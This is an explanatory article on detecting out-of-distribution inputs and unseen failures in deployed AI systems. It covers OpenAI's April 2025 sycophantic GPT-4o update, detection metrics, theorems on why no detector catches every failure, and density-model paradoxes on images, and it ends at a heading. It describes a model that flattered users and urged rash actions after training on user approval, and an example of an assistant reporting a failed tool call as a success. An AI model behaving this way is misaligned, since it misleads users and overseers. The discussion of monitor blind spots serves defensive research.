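# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and novel failures in deployed AI systems without examples of the failure

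## What does it mean to detect a failure nobody has seen before?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while an AI system is in use, that an input comes from a different source than the system's training data. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) whether or not the system fails on it; an input from the same source as the training data is in-distribution. A related task is to catch novel failures, meaning wrong or harmful behaviour of a kind absent from the data used to build the detector. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the name to 2017, though statisticians had been looking for outliers for decades. One example in the survey is a self-driving car, which should warn its driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training.

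### A failure that the launch tests did not measure

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

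OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests before the launch. One group of automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. The behaviour tests generally looked good and the A/B test suggested that people liked the model, but no launch test tracked sycophancy.

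The A/B test was also weak because it partly measured user approval, which the model had been trained to increase. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model's answers more agreeable. Some of the experienced staff who talked with the model before launch reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the metrics and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

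By April 2025, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The failure was new only relative to the launch tests, but that is the sense that matters for a detector, because it has only the data and rules its builders gave it. OpenAI also attributes the failure to changes in training and doesn't mention unusual messages from users, so a detector that compared incoming messages with past ones would probably not have flagged anything.

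### Unfamiliar inputs and failed outputs

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a conversation is safe from the question of whether it is familiar, which gives four possible combinations. Most of the examples below follow the paper's test conversations.

| | Correct output | Failed output |
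|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An everyday question gets an accurate answer | In an ordinary chat, the assistant endorses a user's false belief to please them |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A conversation translated into Swahili, which the training data lacks, still gets a sound reply | A function call returns an error, which never happens in the training data, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded |

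An OOD detector scores each case by how much it differs from the training data, not by how harmful it is. The Swahili conversation may well score high because its words are rare or absent in the training data, and the detector then raises a false alarm over a good reply. The sycophantic chat's prompt comes from the same source as the training prompts, so a detector that reads only prompts would miss the failure. A detector that also reads the reply might catch it, because the reply may be unusual. Feng and colleagues class extreme sycophancy as an unusual response to an ordinary prompt. To reduce false alarms, they suggest that developers add harmless novel cases to the training data so that these no longer count as novel, but someone first has to review each case and decide that it is harmless.

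Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) go further in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that engineers should judge a runtime monitor, a component that checks a neural network during operation and discards unsafe predictions, by the wrong predictions it discards. They define a network's scope as the inputs it answers correctly, and say the monitor should reject everything outside that scope, whether or not the input is familiar. Engineers would still build the monitor by fitting it to the network's own training data, but they would count an alarm as a hit only when the network's prediction was wrong.

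One of their arguments is that nobody can say where out-of-distribution (OOD) begins. They tested a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test photographs step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any line between in-distribution and OOD along that series is arbitrary, but each label the network gives is still either right or wrong.

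The other part is an experiment that simulates a perfect detector, one that flags every OOD picture and no others. Guérin and colleagues could do this because they knew where every picture came from. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures, and three with adversarial pictures, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each pair made 54 trials. In the 18 trials with new classes, the detector's median recall (the share of the network's errors that raise an alarm) was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar pictures. On the altered and adversarial pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

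The 7% probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many novel pictures are in the test. Suppose a network errs on 5% of familiar pictures and on every novel one. With 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel pictures, it makes 1,050 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of them, or 95%. With only 10 novel pictures, the network makes 60 errors and the same detector catches 10, or 17%. When novel inputs are rare, most errors may well be on familiar ones.

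Which monitor looks best also depends on whether monitors are scored on detecting model errors or OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, fits the smallest possible boxes around the network's internal features for its training data and flags any input whose features fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD pictures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, fully adopts their view, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the point that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for model errors.

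Judging a monitor by errors, however, requires someone who can tell which outputs are wrong. This is easy for image classifiers with labelled test sets, as Guérin and colleagues say, but it can be the hard part for a chat assistant. In April 2025, the outputs that turned out to be the failure scored well on OpenAI's own measures. Discarding wrong outputs is surely the right goal, but a developer who cannot yet recognise them may still be able to measure unfamiliarity.

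### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Researchers distinguish two main ways that inputs can differ from the training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels do not, as when a model trained on photographs is given cartoons. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input unchanged. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes that the training data never contained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that has to label an aeroplane. The model has no correct label to give, so semantic shift guarantees an error, while covariate shift does not. An open-ended chat assistant has no fixed list of classes, so the two terms apply to it only by analogy.

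Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found that some left such inputs out of their tests and others treated them as OOD. It argues for a detector that flags new classes but tolerates changes of style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors for image classifiers, likewise counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still call it a dog. Under the broader definition, which depends on an input's source, the same photo is OOD even though it may be harmless. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives medical imaging as a case where developers may want to reject any departure from the training data, including changes of style.

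OOD inputs also vary in how much they resemble the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which are similar to it, to far-OOD inputs, which are plainly different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used a cleaner rule, under which near-OOD data differ from the training data only in meaning and far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so they sorted the ImageNet test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. This makes near-OOD inputs harder to detect almost by definition for ImageNet, whereas for CIFAR-10 their difficulty is an experimental finding.

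### What "without examples" permits

A detector's builders can lack examples of the failure and still have quite different things to work with:

- Normal data only. Guérin and colleagues work this way, fitting the monitor to the training data of the network it watches. They found that even this data needs cleaning: dropping the training pictures that the network itself gets wrong raised the mean recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.
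- Normal data plus unrelated outliers. In outlier exposure, developers collect OOD inputs of some other kind and train the system to be unsure about them. The survey by Yang and colleagues reports much better detection, but also that the gain depends heavily on how the collected outliers relate to the real ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the classes in the two sets apart. In the first version of their benchmark the sets overlapped, which by their own account had silently turned the task into ordinary classification with examples.
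- Known failures of other kinds. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on 85,164 conversations with safe or unsafe labels and tested them on seven sorts of misbehaviour that they had kept out of the training set. They built their own because existing guard models (classifiers trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations) have already learned from vast safety datasets, and nobody outside can be sure what is new to them.
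- A general model and a written description. A developer can give a language model a set of rules and have it judge whether a conversation breaks them, or give an image-and-text model the names of the normal classes and treat a weak best match as a sign of novelty. No examples are necessary, but a rule against a particular failure exists only if somebody thought of that failure.

Under the third and fourth options, the failure may not be entirely "unseen", because a large pre-trained model was trained on much of the internet, which may include descriptions of it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training. They also point out that their own classifiers often missed the held-out failures despite the underlying model's pre-training. When they had a language model search samples of the training set for the held-out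 failures, it usually flagged under 1% of cases as matches, and most of those were false positives.

The term "zero-shot" does little to distinguish these situations. In its older sense, a zero-shot system recognises a class it has no examples of by using what it learned from other classes. A more recent survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the term for detectors that receive the names of the normal classes but no normal images. Under the same heading, it discusses methods that add a list of words unlike those names, and a variant that receives the names of the OOD classes themselves. This variant requires knowing in advance what to detect, and the survey notes that OOD class names are rarely available in practice.

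### Scoring ten cases

Nearly all these detectors end by giving each case a score and raising an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Here are ten invented cases from one assistant, with scores from an OOD detector.

| Score | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Unfamiliar | Failed |
| 88 | Unfamiliar | Correct |
| 81 | Unfamiliar | Failed |
| 74 | Unfamiliar | Failed |
| 62 | Familiar | Correct |
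| 55 | Familiar | Correct |
| 43 | Familiar | Failed |
| 30 | Familiar | Correct |
| 21 | Familiar | Correct |
| 12 | Familiar | Correct |

With a threshold of 70, the detector raises four alarms. It catches three of the four failures, so recall is 75%. The fourth alarm is for one of the six correct outputs, so the false-positive rate is 17%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, is 75% here but drops quickly when failures are rare.

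AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four failures and six correct outputs make 24 pairs. The failure that scored 95 outscores all six correct outputs, those that scored 81 and 74 outscore five each, and the one that scored 43 outscores three. The failure scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79.

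FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the failures. With four failures, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop below 43. Three of the six correct outputs then also raise alarms, so FPR@95 is 50%.

If the target is unfamiliar inputs instead of failures, every unfamiliar case among the same ten scores outscores every familiar one, so AUROC is 1 and FPR@95 is zero. Yet the detector still ranks the failure at 43 below three correct outputs, which is the kind of mismatch Guérin and colleagues criticize.

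Published FPR@95 values also need care because researchers disagree about which cases count as "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat abnormal cases as positive, as in the calculation above, while Lu and colleagues treat normal cases as positive. Lu and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that 95% of normal cases pass, and their FPR@95 is the share of abnormal cases that also pass. Under that rule, the threshold for the table is 88, three of the four failures pass, and FPR@95 is 75%.

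The false-positive rate at a chosen threshold is the only one of these figures a developer can calculate from normal cases alone. Recall, precision, AUROC and FPR@95 all require examples of failures that somebody has already found and labelled.

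## Why can no detector be guaranteed to catch every unknown failure?

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some possible cases and not others. If every failure of some kind falls among the unflagged cases, the detector misses all of them. Only a detector that flags everything rules this out, and its false-positive rate is 100%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% leaves 99% of normal cases unflagged, along with every abnormal case that scores below the threshold.

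Raising alarms at random does not solve the problem. Suppose a detector flags each case with some probability and flags 1% of normal data on average. Some cases must then have at most a 1% chance of being flagged. If a failure produces only those cases, the detector catches at most 1% of them on average, and a developer could do as well by picking 1% of all traffic at random.

The argument applies to any detector, including a language model with a list of rules. It doesn't establish whether real failures fall in the unflagged region, but some surely do. For example, a detector that reads only prompts misses sycophantic replies to ordinary ones. Theorists have therefore asked what a developer must assume about failures for any guarantee to be possible.

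### The best detector when the failures are known

Suppose a developer knows the exact distributions of normal data and failures. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal data at an input x, meaning how tightly normal cases cluster there, and let q(x) be the density of failures. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches failures in proportion to q(x). With a fixed limit on false alarms, the developer should flag inputs in descending order of the ratio q(x)/p(x) until reaching that limit. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), no other detector with the same false-positive rate has higher recall.

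Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that ranking cases by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. They reach the same test by Bayesian reasoning. If a share α of all cases are failures, the chance that case x is a failure is

1 / (1 + (1 − α)p(x) / (αq(x))),

which rises with the ratio. The formula also shows how little a high ratio can mean when failures are rare. If 1% of cases are failures and q(x) is ten times p(x), the chance is only about 9%.

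Without examples of the failure, a developer knows at most p(x), the density of normal inputs, and can flag inputs where it is low. Zhang and Wischik, following a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, interpret this as the ratio test with q(x) set to a constant, because a constant divided by p(x) is highest where p(x) is lowest. Flagging low-density inputs therefore amounts to assuming that failures are spread evenly over the possible inputs. What counts as even depends on how the developer measures those inputs. Sounds spread evenly in decibels are not spread evenly in energy, so switching between the two scales can change which sounds raise an alarm.

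Other detectors rest on different guesses about failures. In outlier exposure, the collected outliers stand in for q(x). Zhang and Wischik show that flagging inputs whose label a classifier is unsure of is also a ratio test. The failures it implies are normal data reweighted towards those inputs. Practically any score can be rewritten this way, so a developer who picks a detector is also guessing what failures will look like, even if they never write the guess down.

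### One detector and two kinds of failure

Suppose each normal case is a single number from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector raises an alarm when the number is above 2.58 or below −2.58, which happens for 1% of normal cases. One kind of failure shifts the numbers upwards to N(4, 1), and the detector catches about 92% of these. Another kind produces numbers very close to zero, from N(0, 0.1²), as a sensor might if it had almost stopped responding. The detector catches practically none of these, because the alarm threshold is almost 26 of their standard deviations from their mean.

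Here is the same detector beside three others that also flag 1% of normal cases:

| Alarm sounds when x is | Recall for shifted failures, N(4, 1) | Recall for central failures, N(0, 0.1²) |
|---|---|---|
| beyond ±2.58 | 92% | almost 0 |
| above 2.33 | 95% | almost 0 |
| within 0.0125 of zero | almost 0 | 10% |
| beyond ±2.81 or within 0.0063 of zero | 88% | 5% |

The second rule is the ratio test for the shifted failures, and it beats the first because it uses none of its allowed false alarms on negative numbers. The third is the ratio test for the central failures, and it catches only 10% of them even though it is designed with full knowledge of their distribution. These failures are at most ten times as dense as normal cases at any point, so a region that holds 1% of normal cases can hold at most 10% of the failures. The last rule divides the allowed false alarms between the two kinds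 of failure and catches some of each, but it would miss nearly every failure from N(1.5, 0.1²).

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most failures at a low false-positive rate. A score that rises as numbers get closer to zero has an AUROC of 0.94 for the central failures, but it catches only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Scoring by low density reverses that ranking, so its AUROC is 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without a few examples of the failure, a developer has no reason to flip the score.

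### A blind spot for every score

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every score has failures it cannot rank better than chance. A detector reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs share a score. Shifting probability among normal inputs that share a score produces a different distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. If failures follow this new distribution, recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold and AUROC is 0.5, even for a detector built with perfect knowledge of the normal data. The proof requires only that normal data contain different inputs with the same score, which is true of practically any score for images or text.

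Their illustration uses points on a plane, with both coordinates drawn independently from N(0, 1), so density depends only on distance from the centre. For the first failure distribution, they flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the signs differ, which empties half the plane. For the second, they rotate every point about the centre until its coordinates are equal, which puts all the failures on a diagonal line. Neither change alters any point's distance from the centre, so a detector that scores by density cannot tell either failure from normal data.

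A different detector, one that checks whether the two coordinates are equal, would catch every failure on the diagonal with almost no false alarms. The theorem implies that each detector has a blind spot, but not that some failure escapes every detector. The sign-flip failure is harder to detect because half of all normal points also have matching signs. Even the best detector catches only 2% of these failures at a false-positive rate of 1%. A hundred such failures are much easier to detect together, because the chance that a hundred normal points all have matching signs is about 1 in 10³⁰. The theorem covers detectors that judge one case at a time. A monitor must work that way to stop a bad answer before anyone sees it, but a developer reading the day's logs can examine many cases together.

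Zhang and colleagues also prove that if failures sometimes produce inputs that the normal source can produce too, no detector can separate the two perfectly, and a more accurate model of normal data can even make a worse detector. They demonstrated this with Glow, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. They treated Glow's own pictures as the normal data, so they knew the exact density of every picture, and used photographs of celebrities as the OOD inputs. The exact density reached an AUROC of 0.96. A smaller model, trained only briefly on 40,000 of Glow's pictures, reached 0.98 because its errors lowered the density of the faces more than that of the normal pictures. The difference is small and comes from one pair of datasets, but it fits the lemma, because the best score is the ratio and an inaccurate p(x) can be closer to that ratio than the exact p(x) is.

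### When can a detector be learned from normal data alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues studied training procedures rather than fixed detectors in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They specify a family of detectors and a set of possible worlds, each of which pairs a normal distribution with a distribution of inputs from unknown classes. Detection is learnable if one training procedure, given only normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in the family in every world in the set as the number of examples grows.

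They first find a condition that any learnable problem must meet when the share of failures is unknown. Let R_in(h) be the average error of detector h on normal cases, R_out(h) its average error on failures, and "min" the lowest value that any detector in the family can approach. Then for every share α of failures,

min [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h).

The condition requires one detector to come close to the best possible result on normal cases and on failures at once. The one-dimensional example does not meet it. A detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on normal cases, and one that always raises an alarm makes none on failures, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of all cases are shifted failures from N(4, 1), the best threshold is 2, which still gets 2.3% of cases wrong. The best threshold also depends on α, and normal training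 data contain no information about α.

A similar condition applies to AUROC. One ranking of inputs must be best for every mixture of the possible failures. The shifted and central failures above require different rankings, so they don't meet this condition.

From these conditions Fang and colleagues derive their impossibility theorems. If any pair of distributions can occur, detection is not learnable for any family that contains more than one alarm rule, essentially because some pairs overlap. So they rule out overlap and assume that normal inputs and failures never coincide. Detection is still not learnable if the family meets three conditions:

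- For every input, it contains some detector that flags it.
- At least one of its detectors can accept infinitely many inputs.
- It has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can split into two groups in every possible way.

The last condition is surprising because in ordinary classification, where the developer has labelled examples of both classes, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning, whatever the distributions. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. The difficulty therefore comes from having no examples of one class, and choosing a simpler network does not remove that difficulty.

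For fully connected neural networks, if normal inputs and failures never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. For digital inputs, that number is always finite. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures, so the guarantee probably has no practical value.

Another of their results, closer to a developer's situation, applies when inputs are bounded and there is a finite list of possible normal distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds, meaning that for each normal distribution, a single detector must do nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every failure distribution that might accompany it. A developer who monitors one product usually has one main source of normal data, but nobody can check whether one detector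 suits every possible failure before knowing what the failures are. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal detection algorithm and should design different algorithms for different situations.

### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for conditions under which detection does work. They also relaxed the standard from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of examples that the developer can state in advance and that is enough in every possible world. Under the non-uniform standard, the training procedure can determine during training whether it has enough examples.

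Even under the looser standard, a detector can't be guaranteed to work just because normal inputs and failures never overlap. The proof compares two scenarios. In the first, normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, the normal data have a tiny gap somewhere in that range, and every failure is the same point inside the gap. If the gap is small enough, the training examples almost never reveal it. A detector that accepts the hidden point misses every failure in the second scenario, while one that rejects every point where a failure might be hidden raises false alarms throughout the first. For any training procedure, there is a scenario in which the expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are failures. If 10% of inputs are failures, that is an error of at least 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

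Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width τ separates every failure from every normal case. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a normal training example and flag everything else. It never misses a failure, because no failure lies that close to a normal case, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows.

To set the number of examples in advance, the developer also needs a limit R on how far apart two normal inputs can be. In the proof, fewer than (2R√n/τ)ⁿ small cubes cover the possible range of normal inputs, where n is the number of dimensions, and the developer collects enough examples to have at least one in every cube that holds a noticeable share of normal data. If R is ten times τ, the bound is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. Real data may well occupy only a few of those cubes, so far fewer examples might be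 enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Without the limit R, a no-free-lunch theorem shows that no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a reliable detector. Suppose a developer collects N examples, and there are 3N widely separated points, of which a random 2N are normal and N are failures. The examples reveal at most N of the normal points. At least 2N points remain, and the data give no way to distinguish the unseen normal ones from the failures. Flagging all the remaining points rejects at least half of the normal cases, while accepting them all misses every failure. If α is the share of cases that are failures, the expected error is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When 10% of cases are failures, this lower bound is 10%, the same error as having no detector.

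Garov and Chaudhuri prove further positive results for densities that change gradually and for convex data, where any blend of two normal inputs is also normal. The table shows what each assumption would mean in a deployed system.

| Assumption | Result | Meaning in a deployed system | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs and failures never coincide | Not learnable | The normal source never produces an input that a failure could also produce | No |
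| A gap of known width separates them | Learnable | Every failure differs from every normal case by a minimum amount, on a measure chosen beforehand | Only for failures already in hand |
| They never coincide, and normal density changes no faster than a known rate | Learnable | Normal traffic thins out gradually before failures begin | In part; large samples may expose a sharp edge but cannot exclude a narrow one |
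| They never coincide, and failure density changes no faster than a known rate | Learnable | Failures vary, and no single input accounts for a noticeable share of them | No; a failure that one exact phrase triggers would break it |
| They never coincide, and normal data are convex with a continuous distribution | Learnable, but with no fixed number of examples | Any blend of two normal inputs is also normal | A developer can refute it but not confirm it |
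| Normal inputs stay within a known range | Gives a fixed number of examples when added to the gap or either gradual-change assumption | Sensor readings or pixel values have known limits | Yes, and engineers can enforce it |

Zhang and colleagues think non-coincidence is a reasonable assumption for common test sets, since nobody expects CIFAR-10's source of animals and vehicles ever to produce a photograph of a house number. But they call it untestable, because no finite collection of pictures can show what the source will never produce. In a chat assistant, the assumption is plainly false for a detector that reads only prompts. Even if the detector also reads replies, a false statement can differ from a true one by a single word, so a wide gap between the two on a measure of text similarity is doubtful.

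Convexity is the easiest assumption to refute for raw images, since blending two photographs gives a double exposure, which an ordinary camera rarely takes. It is more plausible for a machine that runs safely at any setting between two safe combinations of temperature and pressure. The assumption that a gap separates normal data from failures may hold better in a neural network's internal features than in raw inputs, and Garov and Chaudhuri point out that many practical detectors depend on it. A developer can measure how far known failures lie from normal data in those features, but an unknown failure may lie closer.

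Detectors often work reasonably well on benchmarks despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the benchmarks have favourable properties and that the theorems are stricter than practice. The theorems concern how each training procedure performs in the worst world in the set, as if an opponent had chosen it, whereas nobody picks a benchmark to defeat one particular detector. Results for average cases might be more encouraging, but Garov and Chaudhuri leave them to future work. Such results would offer little assurance if someone, such as an attacker, deliberately searched for the region that the detector doesn't flag.

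## Can a model of normal data recognise what does not belong to it?

A density model estimates how probability is distributed over normal data, and a detector can flag inputs to which the model assigns low density. Bishop's 1994 paper proposed this for deciding when to distrust a neural network, because the network has probably seen little training data like the flagged inputs. On images, however, the assumption that failures fall where normal data are sparse turned out to be badly wrong.

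### Training the model and setting the alarm

The developer trains a neural network that outputs a density p(x) for any input x to maximise the average of log p(x) over the training data. Total probability must equal 1, so raising the density on the training data lowers it elsewhere. The developer hopes that everything unlike the training data will therefore get a lower density.

Image models calculate p(x) in several ways:

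- An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each colour value from the values before it. The log density of the picture is the sum of the log probabilities of its values.
- A flow, such as Glow, turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps. Training makes these lists look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The picture's density is the Gaussian density of its list, times a factor for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the picture.
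- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. It gives only an approximate density.

To build a detector, the developer calculates log p(x) for normal examples kept out of training and picks a threshold that, say, 99% of them exceed. Researchers usually report the density of images in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

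### House numbers that score as more normal than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for a detector that flags low density in this case, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

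The whole range of SVHN scores had shifted upwards, so a few odd pictures did not cause the result. Overtraining did not cause it either, because the gap was there throughout training. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher densities to house numbers. But the effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities. Strangely, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers higher densities.

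Newer models have the same problem. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, reproduced the SVHN result with Glow. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found an AUROC of 0.064 on the same pair of datasets for a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Li and colleagues also report that a Diffusion Transformer can fail catastrophically as a detector. The effect is apparently much rarer in tables of measurements, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why. Results on images are therefore a poor guide to how well a density model will work on data such as a machine's sensor readings.

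### The same effect in a plain Gaussian

The paradox can arise without a neural network. Suppose each normal case is a list of 1,000 independent numbers drawn from N(0, 1), and the developer knows this density exactly. The log density of a case is a constant minus half its squared distance from the origin, so it is highest at the origin, where every number is zero.

Normal cases are never near the origin. Each squared number averages 1, so the squared distance averages 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. It rarely strays from that by more than 2. Now suppose a failure halves the spread, so that each number comes from N(0, 0.5²). The squared distance averages 250, the distance is about 15.8, and the log density is higher than that of normal cases by

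(1,000 − 250) / 2 = 375 nats.

The probability of landing in a region is its density times its volume. The probability density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher at the failures than at normal cases, but the failures lie in a ball of half the radius, which has only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 1 part in 10³⁰¹. The loss in volume far outweighs the gain in density, so the normal source essentially never produces these failures.

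Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result for house numbers (SVHN) in much the same way. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average colours and less variation. Zhang and Wischik argue that this is not a paradox, because low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, but data from another source need not be outliers.

### Testing for typical density

If normal cases all have about the same density, a detector can flag cases whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Information theorists call the cases with near-average log density the typical set. In the Gaussian example, the log density of normal cases has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so a single case is enough to detect a failure that scores 375 nats too high.

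Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for batches of inputs. They average −log p(x) over the batch, subtract the average for the training data, and flag the batch if the difference is large in either direction. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out normal data and measuring how large the difference gets by chance. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. An ordinary t-test on the log densities did about as well, so the gain came from checking for differences in both directions rather than from the details of the procedure.

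The test fails when unfamiliar data have an ordinary density. In the Gaussian example, a list of 1,000 ones lies at the typical distance from the origin, 31.6, and so passes, though no random source would ever produce it. The test also failed with a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. Pictures of letters had almost the same range of densities as the clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 pictures in each, compared with 5% of clothes batches. With a VAE trained on the same clothes, it flagged 99% of letter batches of just two pictures, but a developer who had never seen the letters could not have known to choose that model.

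The test also needs batches of inputs, so it is better suited to checking logs in which unfamiliar inputs arrive together than to monitoring a system where a single bad answer must be stopped.

### Simple inputs get high densities

Typicality describes where normal data lie. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, looked instead at the incoming data. If inputs come from a source Q and the model is P, then

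average log p(x) = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how badly P describes data from Q, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the data from Q are and does not depend on P. In the Gaussian example, halving the spread raises the KL divergence from 0 to 318 nats, which correctly lowers the score, but it also cuts the entropy by 693 nats, which raises the score by more and produces the net rise of 375 nats. House numbers on plain backgrounds are less varied than photographs of frogs and trucks, so their scores could rise for the same reason.

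Serrà and colleagues tested this idea on individual pictures, measuring each one's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file. Across a dozen datasets, the densities from models trained on CIFAR-10 fell as file size rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. In a more controlled experiment, they took pictures of random noise and averaged them over increasingly large blocks until each was a single flat colour. The density rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of these pictures resembled the training data.

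Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own count:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A high S(x) means that the model uses more bits to encode the picture than a general-purpose compressor does, as expected if the model was trained on different data. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 1 on flat colours.

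The correction helps little when the unfamiliar pictures are about as complex as the normal ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, it raised the AUROC of the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ only from 0.526 to 0.535. On TinyImageNet, another set of varied photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.642 to 0.589. These near-OOD cases probably resemble what a deployed classifier encounters more than house numbers do.

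### Subtracting a background model

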